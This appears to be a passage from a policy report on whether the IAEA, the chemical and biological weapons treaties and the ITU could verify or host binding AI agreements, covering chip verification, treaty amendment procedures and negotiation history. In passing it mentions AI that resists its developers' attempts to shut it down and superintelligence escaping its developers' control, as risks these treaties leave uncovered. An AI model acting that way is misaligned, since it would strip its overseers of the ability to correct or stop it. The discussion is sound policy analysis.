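Some nuclear methods for finding hidden sites would also work for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors visit data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear plants. Infrared satellite images could reveal the heat from an undeclared site. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface and find uranium particles years after the work stopped, but a calculation leaves no similar trace. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites, which are harder to find.

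What would a significant quantity of chips be? On the assumptions of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, it takes about 11,700 H100 chips running for one day to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for new training. Fewer chips can do the same work in more time, so the number that inspectors must be able to detect depends on how often they come:

11,700 ÷ days between inspections = hidden chips needed

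| Time between inspections | Hidden H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| One year | 32 |
| One month | 390 |
| One week | about 1,670 |

The goal would also keep changing. If better methods continue to cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the monthly figure would fall from 390 chips to 130 after one year and about 43 after two. By contrast, the IAEA still uses values for enriched uranium from its 1980 glossary.

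### Checking what the chips do

These numbers concern missing chips. Declared chips are a harder problem, because a company can run a permitted model and train a forbidden one on the same machines without moving anything, so a seal on a rack doesn't help. The nearest nuclear equivalent is misusing a declared reactor, for example by putting in undeclared uranium to make plutonium. But the uranium must then be taken out and processed, which gives inspectors more chances to notice.

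Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually check how AI chips are used in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Using several at once would help if one failed. In 2025, many of the devices did not exist or had not been seriously tested, so an agency could count chips well before it could confidently tell what they were doing.

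Inspectors would also come close to very valuable secrets. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. That rule is less reassuring for model weights than for the layout of a fuel plant, because an inspector, or someone who had hacked an inspector's equipment, could copy the weights without the owner noticing.

### Could governments ask the IAEA to verify an AI agreement?

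The IAEA's Statute leaves a surprising amount of room for AI inspections. Article III.A.5 lets the agency apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask. The same sentence also covers requests from a single country about its "activities in the field of atomic energy", but grammatically, the limit to atomic energy applies only to these single-country requests. On the most literal reading, the United States and China could sign an AI agreement and ask the IAEA to check it.

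The rest of the Statute weighs against the literal reading. Article II limits the agency's objectives to atomic energy, and the first half of Article III.A.5 describes safeguards as a way to prevent military use of nuclear assistance. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", which would be ideal for inspecting a data centre, but the access is mainly for accounting for nuclear material. Lawyers normally interpret a treaty's words in light of their context and the treaty's purpose, so the literal reading is probably wrong.

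The IAEA has a way to add to its list of materials, as the ozone parties added HFCs to theirs. Article XX allows its Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee its work, to designate "such other material" as source material, the category that includes natural uranium. But calling a chip a source material would be absurd, and the Board has been careful even with real nuclear materials. Neptunium and americium might both be usable in a bomb, but the IAEA monitors them under a separate scheme with the countries concerned instead of adding them to the definitions. Under the standard NPT safeguards agreement, a new designation would also apply to a country only after that country accepted it.

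Existing NPT inspections would not help either. Under the IAEA's model agreement, their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An inspector at a reactor that powers a data centre would therefore have no right to inspect the data centre's chips.

If both governments wanted it, though, the legal doubt might not stop them. The Board takes most decisions by simple majority, so it could accept the task over some members' objections. An objecting country could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under Article XVII, so it would be in a stronger position than the opponents of the HFC amendment were.

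### The amendment that has waited since 1999

The safer route is to amend the Statute. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve an amendment, and then two-thirds of all members must accept it. It then binds every member, including those that voted against it, but members that object may leave.

In October 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but it is still not in force. The IAEA's regular progress reports, most recently *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), record the acceptances up to 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* records two more since then, from Niger and Senegal.

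| Date | Acceptances | Needed | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 62 | 114 | 52 |
| June 2021 | 62 | 116 | 54 |
| June 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 |
| April 2026 | 70 | about 120 | about 50 |

The number of acceptances needed rises as countries join the agency, so eight acceptances in almost seven years have closed the gap by only about two. At that rate of acceptance, the amendment would need about another forty years even if no more countries joined the agency. China, India, Russia and the United States have not accepted it.

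This may exaggerate how slow an AI amendment would be. Many governments have little reason to hurry to approve changes to board seats, and the three earlier amendments, which took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, each took about five years or less. But even five years is a long time in AI. The right to leave is also more dangerous than it looks, because a government that rejected AI inspections could leave an agency that also inspects its nuclear plants.

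### The nuclear bargain

Countries accept nuclear inspectors partly because they get something back. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the IAEA check. In return, they can share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. This exchange still has some influence. After Saudi Arabia made a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, Grossi said the Saudis were preparing to give the IAEA more powers to verify and monitor their programme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*.

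An AI agreement could offer chips, computing time, advanced models and training for local engineers. Altman's July 2026 proposal for an American-led forum takes this approach, making AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In one respect, suppliers could enforce such a deal more easily than a nuclear one, because they can cut off access to a rented model if a country breaks its promises, whereas the country would keep a reactor.

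The offer would be worth less than the offer of nuclear technology was in 1968, because most countries can already buy AI services and download good models for free. It would be worth more if the suppliers first agreed to sell the best chips only to members. Enforcement would be easy because a foreign company could cut off a country's access, but some governments might dislike depending on such a company.

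The larger difficulty is that the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain accept safeguards only voluntarily, and the IAEA checks only selected facilities there. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for these five countries allow for material withdrawn from safeguards, as their agreements permit. An AI treaty on the same pattern would put the lightest checks on the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead start with limits on those two, but neither government has ever accepted nuclear inspection on such terms.

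### AI in nuclear command and control

The use of AI in nuclear command and control is a narrower problem that does fall within the nuclear field. Armed forces could use AI to detect an attack, advise commanders or transmit orders, and a false alarm or bad advice could start a nuclear war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, though the United States and Russia voted against it.

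The IAEA could do little to enforce such promises. Its safeguards cover civilian material, and no nuclear power lets the agency's inspectors into a command centre. Even with access, inspectors would find the promise hard to verify, because an officer may formally make the decision but rely entirely on a computer's assessment, especially with only minutes to decide.

The NPT's review conferences, normally held every five years, are a more natural place to discuss the subject, because the five recognised nuclear powers attend alongside almost every other country. France, Britain and the United States committed themselves to human control at the 2022 conference. But the conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, which they failed to reach in 2015 and 2022, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not take part. A joint statement by the nuclear powers would be quicker and require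 no change to any treaty.

### Should the IAEA do it?

The best argument for using the IAEA is that it already exists, with about 180 members, trained inspectors, secure laboratories and decades of practice at entering sensitive buildings in countries that distrust one another. Its Board must report violations to the Security Council. The IAEA also applies safeguards in Taiwan, which is not a member but makes most of the world's advanced chips. A new UN agency might struggle to include Taiwan. In 2015 the IAEA agreed to monitor Iran's production of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Counting chips would resemble that work more than it would resemble weighing plutonium.

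Most of the IAEA's experience is hard to separate from nuclear work. Its inspectors know reactors and enrichment plants, and the agency would have to hire chip engineers and AI researchers in competition with companies that pay far more. AI would therefore almost completely fail the "same people" condition, which HFCs met so well. The agency's Board also has the wrong membership for AI, since it reserves seats for the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy".

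Money would be a problem from the start. Moore calls the IAEA "chronically underfunded" for the inspections it already does. By default, Article XIV would spread the cost of checking an AI agreement among all members, minus whatever the parties to the agreement paid. Countries with no advanced AI would probably refuse unless the United States and China paid nearly all of it.

Using the IAEA to inspect AI could also damage its nuclear work. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough by the agency's measure for more than ten bombs if enriched further. This dispute leaves the agency little attention for other work. If it also inspected data centres, a government angry about those inspections could retaliate by keeping out the nuclear inspectors.

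A new agency would avoid that risk but would still face the limits of inspection. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage uses the same crisis to argue that access to data centres would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Inspectors can report that a country has broken its promises or shut them out, but other governments then have to decide what to do.

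The NPT's negotiators could assign inspections to the IAEA in 1968 because it had already been checking nuclear material for years. No agency has similar experience with AI. If the United States and China reached an agreement soon, they would probably do better to start with their own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their 1987 missile treaty. The IAEA could help train them, and Article XVI of its statute would let it sign a cooperation agreement with a permanent AI agency later, if its members considered that agency's work related to their own.

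## Could the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover AI risks?

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons already cover one AI risk, because they ban such weapons even when someone uses AI to design them. By contrast, lawyers would have to stretch the IAEA's Statute to let nuclear inspectors examine AI. Nearly every country, including the United States, China and Russia, belongs to both the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. But neither convention has any rules on AI models themselves.

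### A ban based on purpose

The drafters of both treaties used a general purpose criterion so that the bans would cover germs and poisons invented later, which a fixed list would miss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the biological treaty's meetings, explains that everything relevant to that treaty is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit the purpose. A laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government could not justify growing a tonne of them for that purpose. The chemical treaty works in much the same way. It lets a city buy chlorine to clean its drinking water, but treats chlorine as a chemical weapon if an army puts it in shells.

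Both treaties also apply regardless of how someone made the agent. A virus that AI designed for an attack is therefore already illegal, even though nobody had thought of it in 1972. The ozone parties, by contrast, had to amend their treaty before it restricted HFCs.

An AI model is neither a germ nor a poison, though. The treaties also ban some equipment, but only equipment designed for using the weapons, such as a tank for spraying bacteria. A general-purpose model that helps thousands of biologists with ordinary work doesn't fit that description. If a company publishes the weights of such a model without safeguards and someone else later uses it to make a weapon, that person has committed a crime under the national laws that the treaties require, but the company has probably not broken any rule that comes from the treaties.

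Two existing duties come closer to covering the company. Members of the chemical treaty may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what it prohibits, though it is unclear whether this includes unintended help. Article IV of the biological treaty requires each government to take the measures needed to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory. If a government knows that a model would help amateurs make such a weapon and still lets the company release it, the government is arguably failing to prevent that development. But Article IV leaves each government to decide which measures are necessary.

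### How much AI helps

How much this gap matters depends on how much help AI gives. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than a hundred experts and backed by about 30 countries, noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that beginners could succeed.

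In mid-2025, Active Site, an American research group, randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt a series of harmless laboratory tasks with AI or with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the whole series, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the trial is weak evidence about what beginners could do now.

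AI can also help experts do new things. According to Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, American researchers reported in August 2026 that they had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Lewis thinks AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but not easier to use, since a germ may infect the attacker too. This is a fair point about armies, but it is less reassuring about people who don't care whom they infect. Lewis also writes that hardly anyone has ever used a biological weapon, which overlooks Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

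### Chemical inspections and the lists

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 500 staff and has checked compliance with the chemical weapons treaty since 1997. Governments declare what their chemical industries make, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants. Before the pandemic, they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year.

The strictness of these checks depends mainly on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals, such as sarin, that have almost no use except as weapons, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. Countries must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, but inspectors visit a smaller share of them. A government can demand a challenge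 inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

In March 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not on the treaty's lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October, and Russia made its own proposal. The members adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and the changes, the first ever made to the lists, took effect in June 2020. That was about twenty months after the October proposal, which is quick compared with most of the treaty changes described so far.

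Twenty months is a long time compared with how quickly AI can suggest toxic molecules. In 2022 researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It suggested 40,000 in under six hours, including known nerve agents and many new compounds. The researchers made none of them, and many might not have worked. But governments could not assess and list thousands of candidates one at a time.

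The ban on chemical weapons covers new chemicals, because a chemical doesn't have to be on a list to count as a weapon. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was still missing from the expanded lists, and its use was just as illegal. But the declarations and inspections lag behind new chemicals, so a company that makes a small amount of an unlisted poison may have nothing to declare.

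### What the OPCW's advisers proposed

The head of the OPCW asked fifteen experts to study AI during 2025, and their report, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out in March 2026. They found that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis could reduce the expertise and time needed to design a toxic chemical. They were also concerned about automated laboratories that customers control remotely. If a weapons programme needs fewer skilled chemists, the signs that inspectors have traditionally looked for could change.

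Most of the experts' sixteen recommendations are about how the OPCW itself could use AI. For example, software could check governments' declarations for inconsistencies, with staff reviewing the results. The OPCW could also use AI to map the chemicals related to known nerve agents, which might help it prepare for new ones before anyone makes them. Such a map would also be useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would have to guard it closely.

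The recommendations on misuse are much milder and would not oblige a developer to test a model or withhold it. The OPCW should keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that let the public use the tools without identity checks, and then tell these companies about the risks. It should also give governments a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of questions on a synthesis platform.

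The advice to hire data scientists and software engineers shows that the OPCW is much less prepared for AI than the ozone officials were for HFCs. The ozone officials already knew the companies that made HFCs, while OPCW inspectors know chemical plants and have had little to do with the companies that train the largest AI models.

### A treaty without inspectors

The biological treaty has no organisation like the OPCW. Its negotiators worked quickly after the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and many governments thought such weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

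Biology is also hard to inspect. A nuclear inspector can look for missing plutonium, but someone can grow a large amount of bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy it within hours. The equipment also has many innocent uses, and Lewis recalls that earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries.

Governments tried to fix this in the 1990s. They spent more than six years negotiating a protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and a new organisation to carry them out. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

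In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. The treaty's only permanent staff then were the three people in its support unit. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would expand the unit from three permanent posts and one temporary one to seven permanent posts. It would also create a system of scientific advice and another group to negotiate on verification. On new technology, it mostly encourages governments to watch developments, share their experience and write voluntary codes of conduct.

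Every decision needs consensus. The working group failed to finish in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. By August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), though any government could still reopen what it had accepted. They have five days left to negotiate, from 7 to 11 December, before the group's mandate ends. Even if they agree on the draft, the new verification group may not report until the review conference after next, expected in 2032.

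Some delegates are already wondering whether another treaty would suit the work better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

### The American proposal of September 2025

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the treaty's members to use the political opening instead of studying the details of the speech.

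*A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, reports that few details followed. The White House published no plan, and the American delegation submitted no paper to the working group. On 15 December officials from four departments held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI.

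The American position in the negotiations has been narrower than the speech. In February 2026 the United States wanted the future talks on verification to cover only Articles I and II, which contain the basic ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many other delegations wanted them to cover more. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". But it has accepted the need for talks on verification, so Fluegel was at least partly right about the opening.

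AI would probably help the OPCW sooner than the biological weapons treaty, because the OPCW already receives compulsory declarations that software could search. Reports under the biological treaty are voluntary, and in recent years little more than half the members have submitted them, so for many governments software would have no report to compare with other evidence.

Trump's proposal would also use AI to check compliance with the treaty, rather than use the treaty to limit AI. At the same General Assembly, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected international control of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

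### Three ways to go further

Governments could agree on how to interpret the existing treaties, write a code for AI developers, or amend the treaties.

| Step | What it would need | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed interpretation | Biological: consensus. Chemical: consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of those voting | Governments' existing duties to prevent weapons |
| Code for developers | Companies willing to follow it | The companies that sign |
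| Amendment to the biological treaty | Acceptance by a majority of members | Only the countries that accept it |
| Amendment to the chemical treaty | Yes votes from a majority of all members and no votes against, then ratification by every country that voted yes | All members |

An interpretation could make clear that preventing biological weapons includes requiring companies to test powerful models for this danger before release. The OPCW's members did something similar in 2021, when they decided that police use of certain aerosolised drugs that act on the brain was inconsistent with the chemical treaty. They had to vote because Russia and others objected. South Korea's delegate, quoted in The Trench's *OPCW*, said the decision created no obligations and only identified a common understanding. An understanding on AI would have the same weakness, but it would give governments that wanted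 to regulate their companies a reason to do so and make it harder for the others to argue that the treaty had nothing to do with AI.

A code would apply directly to developers, and could include testing models, refusing dangerous requests and protecting the weights from theft. Many large developers already have policies of this kind, so a code would matter most if it brought in the companies that don't. It could do nothing about weights that anyone can already download. Governments may not even agree to recommend a code. In August 2026 the United States wanted to delete a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code for biologists named after a Chinese city, from the working group's report, while China said "acknowledge" was the weakest verb it could accept.

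Only an amendment could create a clear new duty for every country that joined it. The chemical treaty has a faster procedure for changing its annexes, which include the lists, but it covers only administrative and technical changes. Governments could use it to add a new nerve agent, but not to make AI companies test their models, because that would be a new obligation. A full amendment would need at least 97 yes votes from the 193 members, and a single vote against would defeat it. According to CGTN (2025), China's representative complained in November 2025 that division within the OPCW was already straining its tradition of consensus.

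The biological treaty is easier to amend in principle, because no country can veto an amendment. But about 95 countries would have to accept one, which could take many years, as with the London Protocol's amendment on geoengineering. An amendment could also take effect without the United States or China, where companies train most of the strongest AI models.

An interpretation therefore looks like the most useful first step, with a code to fill in the details. Lewis doubts that a body with so many members is the right place to start, because each extra participant makes agreement harder. The Kigali Amendment passed even though any of 197 parties could have objected, but only after the United States had reached separate agreements with China and India. The United States and China would probably have to reach a similar understanding on AI and biological weapons first.

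### What a strong link leaves out

AI-designed weapons are much more closely connected to these treaties than HFCs are to ozone. That connection also limits the treaties, which apply only when someone develops, makes, holds or uses a weapon of a certain kind. They do not cover AI that attacks power grids, helps a government spy on its citizens or resists its developers' attempts to shut it down.

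It would be a stranger case if an AI system made a dangerous virus without any person wanting it to. The virus would still be illegal to keep under the biological treaty, which bans biological agents whose type and quantity have no peaceful justification. The chemical treaty's test depends more on what someone intended, and here nobody would have intended anything. Both treaties require governments to control people and companies, so neither would be much use against the AI system itself.

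Even a strict rule on biological misuse would not limit how powerful AI becomes. A developer could remove dangerous biology from the training data, make the model refuse certain questions and then train a larger one the next year. Governments that wanted a cap on training would have to argue for it on other grounds. The biological treaty's members could in theory amend it to include a cap, but opponents could object that the subject belonged elsewhere, and they would have a stronger case than the opponents of HFC controls had. The work would also fall to a support unit of three or four people, and the treaty has other neglected problems. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

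Some safeguards would still help with other risks. If governments made companies protect their model weights because a thief might use them to design a virus, the same protection would keep out a thief who wanted to attack banks. Requiring tests before release would give officials a reason to examine powerful models. But if the rule applied only at release, a company could keep its strongest model for its own use without having to show it to anyone.

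## Could the International Telecommunication Union host binding AI rules?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) probably does more work on AI than any other treaty body considered so far, but almost none of that work restricts anyone. The ITU is a UN agency in Geneva with 194 member states. It helps governments share radio frequencies, writes technical standards for networks and helps poorer countries build them. It can also adopt binding rules, and at a 2012 conference in Dubai a majority of the countries present did so over the objections of the others.

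### Binding rules and voluntary standards

The ITU's basic treaties are its constitution and a convention that adds detail. Article 4 of the constitution also makes two sets of regulations binding on members. The Radio Regulations divide the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites. The International Telecommunication Regulations set general principles for phone calls and other telecommunications traffic between countries.

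The ITU also publishes technical standards, which it calls recommendations because they are not binding. Many companies follow them anyway so that their equipment works with everyone else's.

When a conference revises either set of regulations, the new text binds only the governments that consent to it. A government that signs must normally apply the revision provisionally. If it makes no decision within three years of the revision taking effect, it counts as having consented. These rules give a government with doubts a good reason not to sign.

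The ITU's constitution defines telecommunication broadly, as sending or receiving signals or "intelligence of any nature", meaning information. The chips in a data centre exchange signals by cable, so a very literal reader could call a training run telecommunication. But Article 6 applies the rules only to stations that provide international services or could disturb other countries' radio. Renting chips to a customer abroad involves an international connection, but the rules would cover only that connection, not the computation the chips perform.

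ITU members would almost certainly have to amend the organization's constitution to limit AI training. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the delegations at a Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body, which meets every four years. That would have been 120 votes at the November 2026 conference if every delegation had been entitled to vote. The amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it. Governments must submit proposed amendments eight months in advance, so the next regular opportunity is in 2030.

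Article 34 of the ITU Constitution already lets a government cut off private communications that it considers dangerous to its security. A government could use this right to block a foreign AI service, but that would not stop the company from training a more powerful model.

### Why radio rules mostly enforce themselves

Suppose two neighbouring countries each want to run a radio station and have two frequencies to choose from. If they choose different frequencies, each gets a clear signal worth 10. If they choose the same one, their signals interfere and are worth only 2 each.

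| | B uses frequency 1 | B uses frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses frequency 1 | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |
| A uses frequency 2 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |

Now suppose an ITU plan gives frequency 1 to A and frequency 2 to B. If A moves to frequency 2, it spoils both countries' broadcasts, and its own result falls from 10 to 2. Neither country needs an inspector to make it follow the plan. Game theorists call this a coordination problem.

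The incentives are different for a limit on AI training. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 10 if both keep to the limit. If only one exceeds it, that country gains a lead and gets 12, while the other gets 2. If both exceed it, each gets 4, because they take the risks of more powerful AI and neither gains a lead.

| | B keeps to the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
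| A exceeds it | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by exceeding the limit, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 4, although both would prefer 10. To make obeying worthwhile, a treaty needs a large enough expected penalty:

chance of detection × cost of the penalty > 2

If losing access to foreign chips would set a country back 5 units, inspectors need a better than 40 per cent chance of catching it breaking the rules to deter violations. The ITU has no inspectors who could detect such violations. Its constitution lets members take disputes to arbitration but provides no sanctions comparable to losing access to chips.

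These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 12, which is based on the assumption that racing ahead alone is good for the country that does it. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape its developers' control would choose a much lower number. If it were 7, A would do best to keep to the limit as long as it trusted B to do the same. If A expected B to cheat, it would still exceed the limit, because 4 is better than 2. An agreement between two governments that saw the danger this way would need reliable monitoring but hardly any penalties.

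Radio rules are not perfectly self-enforcing. A government that doesn't need a frequency loses little by jamming it, and in 2024 several European governments complained to the ITU that Russian signals were disrupting their satellites. Article 48 of the ITU Constitution leaves members "their entire freedom" over military radio, although they must try to prevent interference. A similar military exemption in an AI treaty would exclude some of the most dangerous systems.

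### The Dubai conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations date from 1988, when most phone companies were state monopolies. For each international call, the company in the caller's country paid the company at the other end, often much more than the call cost to deliver. Rich countries made more calls than they received, so the system subsidized poorer ones. Competition and internet calls later eroded that income, and the United States left the payment system in 1997.

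The United States had been wary of such rules for decades. In 1947 it declared that it accepted no obligations under the telegraph and telephone regulations, according to CircleID (2012), a website about internet infrastructure. The declaration did not extend to the main Radio Regulations, which fits the frequency example, since a country that ignored those rules would have harmed its own broadcasts.

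In December 2012, 151 countries met in Dubai to revise the 1988 regulations. Pepper and Sharp, two employees of the network-equipment company Cisco, describe several proposals that would have brought the internet into the treaty. One would have defined the internet and placed it under the regulations. Others covered internet names and addresses, and some would have let network operators charge online services for better quality. At the end of the first week, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and five other countries announced a draft giving governments the right to manage internet names and addresses.

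The United States and its allies feared that governments would use the new rules to justify censorship. Even a rule against spam was controversial. Some African governments wanted one because spam used up much of their international bandwidth, but opponents worried that it would make it legitimate for governments to filter content.

The opponents won most of these arguments. The final treaty does not mention the internet, and its first article excludes the content of communications. It asks governments to try to keep networks secure and to limit "unsolicited bulk electronic communications". A separate, non-binding resolution proposed by Russia supports an active role for the ITU in developing the internet. But the dispute continued because the treaty kept the broad definition of telecommunication, which some people read as covering the internet, according to Digital Watch's *International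 telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)*.

The conference finally split over one sentence in the preamble. Delegates had agreed to mention human rights, and Sudan and Cuba, which were under American sanctions, then suggested adding that states have a right of access to international telecommunication services. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries* quotes a delegate who objected that "human rights are for individuals, not for States". The chairman and the head of the ITU tried to dissuade the supporters. Iran then called for a vote, the only official one of the conference, and the sentence passed. The United States announced it would not sign, and Britain, Sweden and others followed.

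In Dubai, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty did so. IP-Watch (2012) reported that the 55 that did not included Japan and most of Europe, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* blamed the walkout on last-minute wording that extended the treaty to the internet. Pepper and Sharp think the vote on access did more than any other dispute to split the conference. Their explanation fits the final text better, since the opponents had already removed the explicit references to the internet. The United States might have refused to sign anyway, but the vote probably led some less committed governments not to sign.

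### The limits of a majority

The majority could adopt the text but could not bind the other 55 countries. The new regulations were due to take effect in January 2015 for the countries that accepted them, while the others could keep the 1988 version. Hamadoun Touré, then head of the ITU, said the signatories represented most of the world's people. But the countries that refused to sign carried most of the internet's traffic, according to another CircleID (2012) article. Traffic probably mattered more than population for a treaty about networks.

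These countries also lost very little by refusing to sign. The revised regulations still allowed special arrangements between network operators, including those in countries that had not signed, so an American company could keep exchanging traffic with a Russian one. The Kigali Amendment, by contrast, will restrict HFC trade with countries that stay out.

If a majority outvoted the United States to adopt limits on AI, the treaty would not cover the companies that train many of the strongest models. The remaining members could try to pressure the United States by restricting trade, but US companies design most of the chips those members need.

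### The ITU's work on AI

The ITU's first resolution devoted to AI, *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), directs the agency to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and to stay within its mandate. It covers using AI to run networks more efficiently and building networks that can support AI, but it doesn't mention limits on what developers may train.

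By March 2026 the ITU had published or was preparing more than 470 AI standards and related publications, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Some deal with managing mobile networks or measuring AI's effect on the environment. An ITU security study group is working on ways to identify AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and decide which ones to trust. The ITU has also helped produce papers on standards for detecting deepfakes.

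The ITU's best-known AI project is AI for Good, which it has run since 2017 with other UN bodies. Its annual summit promotes uses of AI in areas such as health, farming and disaster warnings. In 2025 the summit and a related UN event drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries. These meetings have made the agency a familiar place to discuss AI, but people come partly because they don't have to agree to any limits on it.

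Standards can still become binding if governments write them into law or companies put them in contracts. Tech Policy Press reported that Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the agency is, while China has organised itself to take part. The article argues that standards bodies make the real rules when governments cannot agree on treaties. That is plausible for standards on identifying AI agents, since companies want their agents to use one another's services. A voluntary standard capping training would give them no such benefit.

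### What governments decided in Doha

The 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November. Before it began, the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214. The proposal would also have prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. African, Arab and European countries, Australia, and a group made up of China, India and Vietnam proposed more modest changes.

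CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 countries attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. They agreed to develop AI standards for security and interoperability, and to build technical expertise in developing countries. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work, so the American proposal did not stop it. But the ITU restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so it is unclear how much of the American wording survived.

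It is also unclear what the conference decided about the International Telecommunication Regulations. Some governments wanted to reopen them, and others wanted to end the process for reviewing them. CircleID noted that the ITU's closing announcement did not settle which side prevailed. Nobody had expected changes to the ITU's constitution or convention, according to *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), a guide by the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet.

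Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the ITU said its members had reached consensus on their priorities. That is a much better result than Dubai's, but governments mostly agreed to standards, advice and training.

### Where the major powers stand

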